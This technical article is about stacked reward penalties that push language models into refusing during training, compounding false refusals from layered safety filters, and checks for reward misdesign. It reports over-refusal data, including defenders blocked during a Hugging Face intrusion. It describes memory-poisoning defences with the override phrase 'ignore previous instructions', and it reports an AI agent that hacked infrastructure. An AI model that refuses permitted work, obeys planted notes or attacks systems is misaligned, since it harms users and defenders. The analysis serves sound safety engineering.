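+√7 if x is positive, −√7 if x is negative

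or about ±2.65. The amount cancels out. If the reward for success is 1 and every attempt loses 0.03 to penalties, a success scores 0.97 and a failure −0.03, yet the failure pushes research down exactly as hard as the success pushes it up. Research therefore becomes more frequent only if more than half of the attempts succeed. By the earlier rule, p > L/R, trying is worthwhile at any success rate above 3%.

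Without the penalty, a failed attempt would tie with the stock replies, and the group would not change the policy. Only successes would change it, so any success rate above zero would be enough to escape the stock replies. In this situation, a penalty of any size raises the threshold from 0 to 50%. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread keeps the threshold at 3%.

Normalising each term separately, with equal weights, is worse still. Every research attempt gets −2.65 from the penalty column, and a successful one also gets +2.65 from the correctness column. A success therefore nets zero and a failure −2.65, so research can't become more frequent at any success rate. Liu and colleagues allow weights, which they apply after normalising, and a weight of 0.03 on the penalty column brings the threshold back to 3%. A developer who switches to GDPO therefore has to move the old weights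 to the normalised columns, or a penalty that was meant to be tiny will count as much as getting the answer right.

Such groups also become rare. If the assistant does the research in one attempt out of 1,000, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain any research at all. The other groups contain only stock replies with the same score, so the model learns nothing from them, as in the third phase of Krishnan and Evans's run.

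This holds no matter how bad the shared score is. *PowerAtlas* (2026), which trains language models to schedule electricity use and computing together, proves this and gives the example of a group in which every output is malformed and receives the same penalty. It therefore first trains its model on worked examples, so that the model already produces some well-formed outputs when reinforcement learning begins.

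The proof covers only the reward. Many recipes also include a term that penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning, and this term can still change a collapsed model. If the reference model did the research, the term pushes the collapsed model back towards doing it. But it pushes equally to undo training's other changes, including the removal of faults by the penalties.

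## When safety filters around a deployed model are layered

A deployed model no longer learns from a score, so a badly set filter can't push it into the inaction trap. But a false refusal leaves the research assistant's user with no answer, just as the stock reply would, and every filter developers add brings its own mistakes.

### Before, inside and after the model

Some filters check the request before the model sees it, and others check what the model produces. The simplest look for fixed phrases or for strings that don't resemble ordinary text, without using a classifier. Other safeguards act inside the model while it writes. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally to produce each token) and estimates whether the exchange is harmful. Some safeguards change how the model answers, for instance with a standing instruction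 to be cautious. An agent that keeps notes between conversations may also have filters on what it stores and recalls.

When filters are layered, any one of them can usually block a request. Layering is meant to make dangerous requests get past every filter, but harmless requests must pass them all too.

### How small error rates add up

Let fᵢ be the share of harmless requests that filter i blocks. A harmless request gets past that filter with probability 1 − fᵢ. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the chance of getting past all n of them is the product of these terms, so

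combined false-refusal rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Seven filters that each independently block 1% of harmless requests together block 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. This is slightly less than the sum of 7%, because two filters sometimes block the same request.

The same formula applies to an agent that passes through one filter many times. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of actions, it stops 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%, of 100-action tasks at least once. Reducing that to 5% requires a wrongful-block rate of about 0.05% per action. If seven filters check every action, each can wrongly block only about 0.007% of actions.

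Real filters rarely make independent mistakes, since many of them react to the same words. Take two filters with the same rate f, and let ρ be the correlation between their false alarms, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Both filters block the same harmless request with probability f² + ρf(1 − f), so together they block

2f − f² − ρf(1 − f)

If two filters each block f = 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1.99% when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, about 1.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 1% when ρ is 1. For any number of filters that only block, the combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. Seven filters at 1% can block from 1% to 7% of harmless requests, depending on how much their errors overlap.

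A lower average false-refusal rate can hide a worse problem for some users. Suppose 2% of harmless requests look risky, and each of the seven filters blocks a random half of those and nothing else. Each filter still has a false-refusal rate of 1%, and the combined rate is only 1.98%, but the filters together block 99% of the risky-looking requests. A nurse who asks about lethal doses or an analyst who studies malicious code may write such requests every day at work, so a developer should measure the false-refusal rate for these users separately.

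### Seven safeguards measured together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared an assembled stack, with all the filters running together as deployed, to its parts. They built their stack around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023.

Two of the seven safeguards examine the text itself, one for wording to which the model assigns low probability and one for unusual tokens. Two more are probes, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer. The fifth is a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies requests and answers. The sixth is a system prompt that makes refusal more likely. The seventh, an aggregator, makes four copies of the request with some characters swapped, has Vicuna answer each copy, and returns one of the refusals or one of the non-refusals, whichever are in the majority.

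Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the two text filters and the two probes so that each would block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They then tested them on 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which match harmful prompts in the same benchmark, and 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals.

| Safeguard | False refusals, 100 matched prompts | False refusals, 400 OR-Bench prompts |
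|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna alone) | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Probe, early layer | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Probe, middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Cautious system prompt | 39% | 86% |
| At least one safeguard, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Independence formula | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

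Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 matched prompts between them. Stacked, they refused those 60 and 23 of the 40 that every safeguard had allowed on its own. The 23 extra refusals are an interaction effect, so a developer who tested each safeguard alone and merged the lists of refused prompts would not have predicted them. On OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts.

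The formula's prediction of 81% is close to the measured 83%, but probably by coincidence. Vicuna refuses 8 of the prompts with no safeguard, and the formula counts those refusals seven times, as if they were independent. If every safeguard's rate includes the same 8 prompts, and only the refusals each one adds are independent, the prediction falls to 68%, which is 15 points below the measured rate.

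The formula assumes that a filter either blocks a request or does nothing. The system prompt and the aggregator never block a request, but they change the conditions under which Vicuna answers, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to this. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model refuses when its caution exceeds 0.5. A harmless request starts at 0.1, and the cautious prompt and the scrambled characters each add 0.3. Either safeguard alone raises the caution to 0.4, so the model answers, but both together raise it to 0.7, so it refuses. The altered text also changes the activations that the probes read.

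The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The only smaller stack tested on harmless prompts left out the guard model and kept both altering parts. It still refused 82% of the matched prompts, so removing a safeguard that refuses 26% by itself prevented only one refusal. A developer who dropped the guard model to reduce false refusals would have gained almost nothing, even though its individual rate suggests otherwise.

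These numbers describe an old model and prompts chosen to look risky. At its threshold, the middle probe blocked only 1.8% of the ordinary instructions but 26% of the matched prompts. The 83% is therefore closer to what the nurse would face than to an average over all users. With 100 prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, refused half of the matched prompts before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any safeguard. Its stack refused every prompt in both sets, so those results can't show how the parts combine.

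### Four memory defences that rarely fired

On ordinary conversation, a stack can be nearly free. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested an agent that extracts notes from a long conversation, stores them and retrieves the ten most similar notes for each question. An attacker could plant a false note, so the agent had four defences:

- A list of patterns blocks turns with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".
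- An origin check blocks turns that didn't come from the user.
- A language model reads each turn and blocks it if it looks suspicious.
- The same language model reads each retrieved note and drops it if it seems untrustworthy.

The test covered the first 150 turns of five conversations, with 255 questions and three runs of every setup. Nobody had planted anything, so every block was a false alarm.

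Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from any single defence or from all four together. The full stack scored 4.7 points higher than the undefended agent, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes the notes that the agent extracts afterwards, and accuracy in one conversation moved by 9 points under a defence that never fired. The experiment could easily miss a loss of one or two points. The stack used 4.5% more tokens, 1.5% for checking turns and 3.0% for checking notes.

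Accuracy reflected little of what the note checker did. Running alone, it dropped 169 of the 7,650 notes it checked (2.2%). In a blind audit of 50 of these drops, 48 had no justification in the note's content. Of those 48, 26 removed a note relevant to the question, and in 3 the undefended agent had answered correctly while the defended one did not. An agent can often answer from the other nine notes, so a filter can withhold much evidence before accuracy falls.

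The note checker also provides a test of the formula. With ten notes per question and an error rate of 2.2%, independent mistakes would remove at least one note from 20% of questions, but the measured share was 14.9%. The mistakes overlapped because the checker checks a note again every time it is retrieved, and each note it dropped was dropped 2.4 times on average. The checker receives only the short note, without the question or the original turn, so Bhowmik suggests giving it both.

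The assembled stack had a fault that testing each defence separately could not reveal. Each defence wraps the next one in the code, and the note checker expected direct access to the store. With the other defences in between, it crashed on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs, and points out that if the checker had failed silently, the result could have looked valid. A checker that approved every note without raising an error would have made the stack's drawbacks look smaller and its protection look stronger than they were. An earlier version of the code had a related fault, because it treated a failed check as approval.

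Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack refused most harmless prompts, while Bhowmik's hardly interfered. These results don't conflict, because Bhowmik's defences almost never fired and so had almost no opportunity to interact. Two of the four memory defences never fired, and the turn checker blocked the same 3 of 750 turns in every run. The origin check couldn't fire because the conversations don't record where a turn came from. Bhowmik leaves open what would happen on traffic that triggers the defences more often.

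### What one guardrail costs a robot

Safety filters can stop an agent from finishing harmless tasks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 harmless household tasks to a simulated robot that gets its plans from the language model GPT-4o. They tested six guardrails, which filter the robot's instructions, plans or actions, one at a time. The table shows some of the results.

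| Guardrail | Harmless tasks interrupted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard on the plan and a camera image | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard on the plan | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard on the plan | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe, rules a language model writes, for each action | 91.0% | 11.3% |

The robot fails about a third of the tasks even without a guardrail, so some interruptions don't reduce the number it completes. EMBGuard interrupted 31 tasks in 100 but lowered the number completed by 19. The settings that interfered least were also weak against attacks. AgentSpec failed to intervene in about 80% of the episodes with malicious instructions, compared with 7% for RoboSafe.

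Wang and colleagues didn't stack the guardrails, but their rates for individual guardrails put bounds on the combined effect. If a developer ran Llama Guard and EMBGuard on the same text plans, and either could block a task, the pair would interrupt between 31% and 53% of harmless tasks. The figure would be 46% if their mistakes were independent.

### Flags that add up before a block

One remedy is to have a filter add to a running risk score instead of blocking on its own, so that the system blocks only when the score passes a threshold. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes this for government chatbots. Some of their users can't easily go elsewhere, and an anomaly detector may flag the phrasing of non-native speakers or people with cognitive disabilities as suspicious.

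The design has seven layers. Patil assumes false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 3.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 0.5% for five of them and about zero for the other two. If any layer could block a query on its own, the formula would give a combined false-alarm rate of 7.8%. In the proposed design, the three layers with the highest rates only raise flags, and Patil assumes that 30% of flags lead to a block, which lowers their rates to 1.05%, 0.3% and 0.75%. Another layer, which compares the judgements of several models, runs on only about 7.5% of queries and adds 0.04 percentage points. The combined rate is then 2.6%.

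That fall from 7.8% to 2.6% is calculated from assumed rates. Patil took the rates from published work on similar filters and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in a deployed CivicShield. The result depends heavily on the share of flags that become blocks. It is 1.2% if the share is 10%, and 4.0% if it is 50%. The calculation also gives each flag its own 30% chance of becoming a block, so it doesn't model how several flags add up.

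A simple way to combine the three flagging layers is to block a request only when at least two of them flag it. With Patil's rates and independent mistakes, this rule would wrongly block about 0.15% of harmless requests. If the layers' false alarms overlapped completely, it would wrongly block 2.5%, the second-highest of the three rates. Overlap therefore lowers false refusals when any one filter can block but raises them when two must agree, so a developer who changes the rule may also need to change the filters.

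Requiring filters to agree before blocking a request also lets more dangerous requests through. Three independent filters that each catch 80% of dangerous requests together catch 99.2% when any one can block, but 89.6% when at least two must agree.

Patil also ran a separate simulation of four layers on 1,436 scenarios. Raw flags gave a false-alarm rate of 13.8%. The rate fell to 2.9% when the system blocked only if a known pattern matched, the risk score was high, or the filter for meaning raised a flag on at least two turns. The system blocked none of the 550 harmless single-message prompts from two public benchmarks. But one message can't raise flags on two turns, so a harmful message that only the filter for meaning recognises would presumably pass too. Patil's comparison with other systems makes the trade-off look better than the evidence supports, because it pairs the 2.9% with a detection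 rate of 72.9% that belongs to the raw flags.

### A second check instead of a refusal

A flag can also send the exchange to a better filter, which makes the decision. A harmless request then gets no answer only if both filters are wrong, so the false-refusal rate is

f₁ × f₂

where f₂ is the second filter's error rate on the harmless requests that the first one flagged. Suppose f₁ is 5% and f₂ is 2%. The two stages together refuse 0.1% of harmless requests, while two independent filters with those rates would refuse 6.9% if either could block. In practice f₂ is probably higher than the second filter's average error rate, because the flagged requests are the ones that look most dangerous.

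Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has deployed a system of this kind. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters meant mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation, which classified requests and answers separately, increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In the new system, a probe screens every exchange. If it flags one, a larger classifier evaluates the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

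Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation, based on traffic from a different model, Claude Opus 4.0. According to the system's technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it uses one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads whole exchanges.

The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a summary of the work. If every flag led to a refusal, about one exchange in 18 would get no answer. The final refusal rate is 0.05%, so the second stage clears roughly 99 of every 100 flagged exchanges. The developers can therefore set the probe's threshold low, which they need to do because the larger classifier never sees an exchange that the probe passes.

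These are the company's own figures, from one model and one month, averaged over all users. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of queries closest to the forbidden subjects, such as those from working chemists, 5% of those queries would get no answer. Also, if an agent took 100 actions per task, each with a 0.05% risk of a false block, about 5% of its tasks would include one.

### A fallback answer or model

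Some blocks will still be wrong, so what the user is offered next matters. Patil's chatbot uses "soft blocks", which offer a human agent or another way to get help. A mistaken soft block is still a false refusal, because the chatbot hasn't answered the user, but the user may get help soon. Patil estimates that passing a case to a person takes 2 to 15 minutes.

RoboSafe reports a violation to the robot's planner, which may find a safer way to do the same task. In tests by Wang and colleagues, RoboSafe interrupted 91% of harmless tasks. The robot completed 11.3% of all the harmless tasks, so at least 2.3% succeeded after an interruption. This recovery was small, and the robot took 4.45 times as long per task as it did with no guardrail.

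Filters also break down. CivicShield refuses to respond if its safety classifier fails, which is cautious but causes false refusals during outages. If each of seven filters is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is down about 0.7% of the time. A simpler backup filter would keep the service running instead of approving everything as Bhowmik's early code did.

An incident in July 2026 showed the value of a fallback model. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, Hugging Face's security team first tried leading models hosted by other companies. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious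 code. Kumari, in *Decoded*, reports that this happened repeatedly. The safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirms the use of GLM 5.2. The Decoder reports that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

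Kumari adds that OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models, which it had been testing with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The filters that hindered the defenders therefore didn't hinder the attacker. The case rests mainly on the company's own account and doesn't establish whether separate filters blocked the requests or the models declined them. It is good evidence that false refusals can obstruct urgent defensive work, but weaker evidence that layering was the cause.

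Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post for the security research group Cisco Talos, that increasingly restrictive models hamper defenders during an incident. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* quotes Hugging Face's advice to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. An organisation that runs a model without the provider's filters has to prevent misuse itself.

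Providers can also offer a less restricted model to approved users. SC Media names OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as programmes that control access to the companies' most capable models for security work. Such a programme lets the provider check who is asking, which it can't tell from the wording of a request, but it helps only people who obtained access before they needed it.

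## How to detect that penalties interfere

Most of the failures described so far became apparent only after a training run had collapsed or a stack of filters had begun to refuse harmless requests. Developers can find many of them earlier. The reward is ordinary code, so they can run it on any answer, including one written by a person, before training starts.

### Five hand-made examples

The check that takes the least work uses five examples. For the research assistant, the developers write an ideal run, an honest attempt that fails, a vague answer after a single search, the stock reply and an answer with an invented citation. They agree to rank them in that order, from best to worst, and then score all five with the complete reward. The scores in this table are invented.

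| Example | Judge's grade | Length | Unsupported claims | Tone | Failed calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal run | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Honest failed attempt | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Quitting after one search | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Stock reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented citation | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The ideal run ranks first, as it should, but the honest attempt ranks last. Removing either the length penalty or the penalty for failed calls would raise its score to 0.1, above the stock reply, so it falls below the stock reply only when both penalties apply. The invented citation ranks second because its 0.3 penalty is small next to the 0.7 that the judge gives a convincing fake.

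The totals also show how likely success must be for trying to outscore the stock reply. If success scores 0.6 and an honest failure scores −0.1, trying scores higher on average whenever the chance of success is above one in seven. If a failed attempt instead ends in an invented citation, trying scores higher at any chance of success.

The examples should go through the same code that processes rewards in training. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox imagines a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the training code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision loses no more than arriving earns. Discounting can also change how the examples rank, so the totals should include it.

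### Driving rewards that favoured a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of test on published work. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and studied 10 of them in detail, often by writing to the authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

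It is easy to write a reward that scores driving and crashing above staying parked. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, so it ends with 3, while a parked car has 0. The imbalance was greater in the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. Knox and colleagues list it as 1 for each metre of progress and a loss of at most 0.00002 for collision damage, so the worst possible collision cancelled 0.02 millimetres of driving. A crash also ended the trip and any further reward, which gave the car some reason to avoid one, but setting off always earned more than staying parked.

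For all nine rewards, including the two that passed, Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked, and compared the result with human accident rates. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

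One of those two was Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections, which gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. If each step lasts 0.2 seconds, a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1. Ignoring the small step penalties of a moving car, crossing then scores higher on average than waiting as long as fewer than 18% of crossings end in a crash. In the harder scenarios the limit was 60 seconds, so the step penalties for waiting add up to 3 and raise that threshold to 36%, even though the collision penalty is the same.

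The collision penalties in these rewards were too weak to make leaving the car parked the better choice, which is the opposite mistake from the inaction trap. The same comparison catches both. Designers may have kept the collision penalty low to avoid that trap, but Knox and colleagues would rather raise it during training, as Kumar and colleagues did with their robot's penalties.

The estimates are rough. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre trip where a paper gave too little information. They also didn't discount future rewards, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game. But they expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same qualitative results, and a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

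The paper proposes eight checks, and several of the others also apply to stacked penalties. One is for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, and 13 of the 19 papers had such terms. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another is for overlap, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same dent. A third is whether the designers tuned the reward by trial and error. In all eight papers that described the design process, the designers adjusted terms or weights until the trained car behaved well enough.

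Hand-made examples miss any behaviour that nobody thought to write down. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an attempt in which training produced something odd, editing out only the odd part and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the odd behaviour.

### Sampling the untrained model

Hand-made examples show how a behaviour scores but not how often the model will produce it. To find that out, developers can have the model answer 1,000 questions before reinforcement learning begins, score each answer separately on every reward term, and sort the answers into genuine attempts and stock replies.

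Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of the four penalties deducts 0.3, and that they fire on 45%, 30%, 5% and 40% of attempts but never on stock replies. The penalty load, which is the average total deduction per attempt, is then 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. If the judge gives attempts 0.33 on average and stock replies 0, the reward margin is 0.33, which is smaller than the load. Each penalty would still pass a test on its own, because none deducts more than 0.135 on average.

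Developers can use the same samples to find which penalties overlap. Two unrelated penalties that each apply to 10% of answers should both apply to about 1%. If both apply to 6%, their correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56, and the developers should check whether they penalize the same fault. The developers can also estimate the variances and the covariance in Li and Shi's formula, which determine whether the penalties or the outcomes will have more influence on group comparison.

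Margin and load should be calculated separately for easy and hard questions. An overall margin of 0.33 could be the average of 0.61 on the easy half and 0.05 on the hard half, which would hide that the model is better off declining the hard half.

Sampling can miss a rare fault that training may later make common. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 answers has a 61% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The untrained model may also never give the stock reply, in which case the developers have to write examples themselves to estimate P₀.

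### Distances between reward functions

Another way to check a new penalty before training is to measure how much it changes the reward function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance for this called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). EPIC ignores potential-based shaping, which can change every reward value without changing the best policy. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work because it counts those changes as differences.

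EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form. For a move from state s to state s′, it takes the average reward for random moves out of each state, adds γ times the average for s′ and subtracts the average for s. It then adds a constant to centre the result. Shaping with a potential Φ changes the averages by exactly the amounts needed to cancel γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves:

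distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between learnt rewards for a simple maze and the true reward, then trained agents on each. Agents trained on the two closest rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07, scored −5.5 and −5.6 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on rewards at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 scored −27 and −31.

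They also built a reward to fool the distance measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. The distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 on moves sampled from a random agent and almost zero on an expert's moves, yet agents trained on the built reward scored −30. Mixing random and expert moves raised the distance to 0.40. A penalty that applies only in rare situations can look harmless in the same way if the sample doesn't include those situations.

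Gleave and colleagues also proved that optimising the wrong reward loses an agent at most 16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) times the distance. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, is larger when the sample covers the agents' moves poorly. If the reward has about the same size at every step, no two policies can differ in return by more than 2‖R‖ / (1 − γ), so the bound is useful only for distances below about 1/8.

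EPIC can miss a penalty that encourages the agent to stop early. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists a constant shift among the changes that preserve the policy and that EPIC therefore ignores. But as Knox points out, a shift is harmless only if all attempts from a given state last equally long. The falling robot's three penalties added up to 0.13 on every step, which is a constant shift. The developers can avoid the problem by treating the end of an attempt as a state where the agent stays and earns 0 forever, because the penalty is then no longer a constant shift.

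*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between two rewards using information about how the environment responds to actions. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the loss from optimising the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.856 with the STARC distance and 0.778 with the EPIC distance.

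The estimates were less reliable in a larger simulated task. The distance between a reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but Skalse and colleagues estimated it at 0.90. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The order is right but the sizes are wrong, probably because the method adds up absolute values, so noise increases the distance instead of cancelling out. A developer who uses it should therefore include a reward known to be equivalent, to see what estimate a true distance of 0 produces.

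Using either measure on the research assistant would be awkward. For each move, EPIC also needs the rewards of random moves that may be impossible in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learnt rewards are inaccurate on such moves because the moves lie outside their training data. The judge in a language model's reward is also a learnt model, and grading a random pair of unrelated texts would be a strange task for it.

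The more basic limit is that a penalty is supposed to change the reward, so a large distance shows that the reward changed a lot, but not whether the new ranking of behaviours is better.

### Comparing the reward with people's rankings

The trajectory alignment coefficient compares a reward with people's preferences, so it needs no reference reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some attempts, rank the same attempts by total reward, and compare the two rankings pair by pair:

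coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

The five hand-made examples form ten pairs. The full reward orders five pairs as the developers want and five the other way round, so the coefficient is 0. The judge's grade alone gets six pairs right and four wrong, for a coefficient of 0.2. So the four penalties made the ordering slightly worse.

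Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if both attempts in each pair start from the same situation. For the research assistant, this means comparing answers to the same question. Estimating the coefficient doesn't take many examples. In a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 attempts closely matched those from 1,200.

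In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of rewards for this grid world. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, against 50 for the others, so it didn't save much labour.

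The coefficient gives every pair the same weight. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a driving reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rank it below. Only this pair out of six is wrong, so the coefficient is 0.67. That may look acceptable, but the wrong pair is the one that matters most. Some participants in the first study complained that the score alone was too condensed, and most preferred a version with a chart of the two rankings. Developers should look at the list of wrong pairs as well as the score.

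### Logging each term during training

None of these checks can predict how the model will change, so developers should log each penalty separately during training, along with task success on questions outside the training set, the spread of rewards within groups, the variety of answers and the share of stock replies. Knox similarly recommends keeping shaping rewards in a separate function and plotting the true return next to the shaped one.

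The number of penalties can fall because the model makes fewer errors or because it attempts fewer answers. Dividing that number by the number of attempts, instead of the number of answers, separates the two. Suppose that at the start of training, 800 of 1,000 answers are genuine attempts and 400 contain an unsupported claim. Later, only 200 are attempts and 100 contain such a claim. The share of flagged answers has fallen from 40% to 10%, but half of all attempts still contain the fault, so the whole drop comes from the model making fewer attempts.

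The rate per attempt can also fall because the model has learnt to phrase unsupported claims in ways the detector misses. The detector's logs will not show this, so somebody has to read samples of unflagged answers. This reading should continue throughout training, because the detector may work well at first and stop working later.

In Krishnan and Evans's run, the spread of rewards within a group shrank before all the drafts became identical. The spread also shrinks when the model gets almost every question right, so developers have to read it alongside task success. Logging the spread of each term shows which one most affects the comparison within a group. If the code has a floor, the share of answers that reach it is also worth logging.

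### Switching penalties on and off

Logs can show that something went wrong without showing which penalties caused it. To find out, developers can train the model with different combinations of penalties and compare task success. Composite rewards aren't comparable across these runs because each combination defines the reward differently.

Suppose that the model solves 80% of its tasks without penalties, 76% with penalty A, 75% with penalty B and 31% with both. If the two losses simply added up, success with both would be 71%. The interaction effect is the difference:

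0.31 − 0.76 − 0.75 + 0.80 = −0.40

Testing each penalty separately would have predicted a loss of 9 points, but the real loss is 49. (These are invented numbers, like the others in this part.)

The calculation misleads when the success rate is close to zero. If A and B each cut it from 80% to 10% and both together cut it to 0, the interaction is +0.60. The result is positive because the success rate can't fall below zero, not because the penalties help each other.

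Five penalties can be switched on or off in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A half design tests 16 of them, for example all those with one, three or five penalties switched on. These runs are enough to estimate a baseline, the effect of each penalty and the interaction within each of the ten pairs, provided that interactions among three or more penalties are negligible.

Assuming that three-way interactions are negligible is risky for penalties, because an inaction trap behaves like a threshold. Suppose training collapses only when A, B and C are all on. The half design can't distinguish the effect of this trio from an interaction between D and E, so the analysis estimates as large an interaction for D and E as for any pair among A, B and C. One more run with only D and E on would show that they don't cause the collapse.

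Many teams would probably prefer to leave out one penalty at a time. For five penalties this takes seven runs: one with all of them, one with none and five with one missing. The results can mislead in two ways. If two penalties are each enough to cause the collapse, removing either one changes nothing and both look harmless. If the total is only just too large, removing any one penalty prevents the collapse, so all five look responsible. Comparing the run without penalties to the run with all of them still shows whether the stack as a whole does damage.

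Chance differences between runs can hide an interaction, because two runs with identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) can end with different success rates. If the standard deviation between such runs is 5 points, the interaction estimated from four single runs has a standard error of 10 points. An effect of −40 points would stand out, but one of −10 would not. Running each of the four combinations four times would halve the error to 5 points, but would take 16 runs for one pair. The half design gets the same precision for all ten pairs from its 16 runs, because every run contributes to every estimate. However, it has no spare runs to measure the noise, so the developers have to repeat some of its runs.

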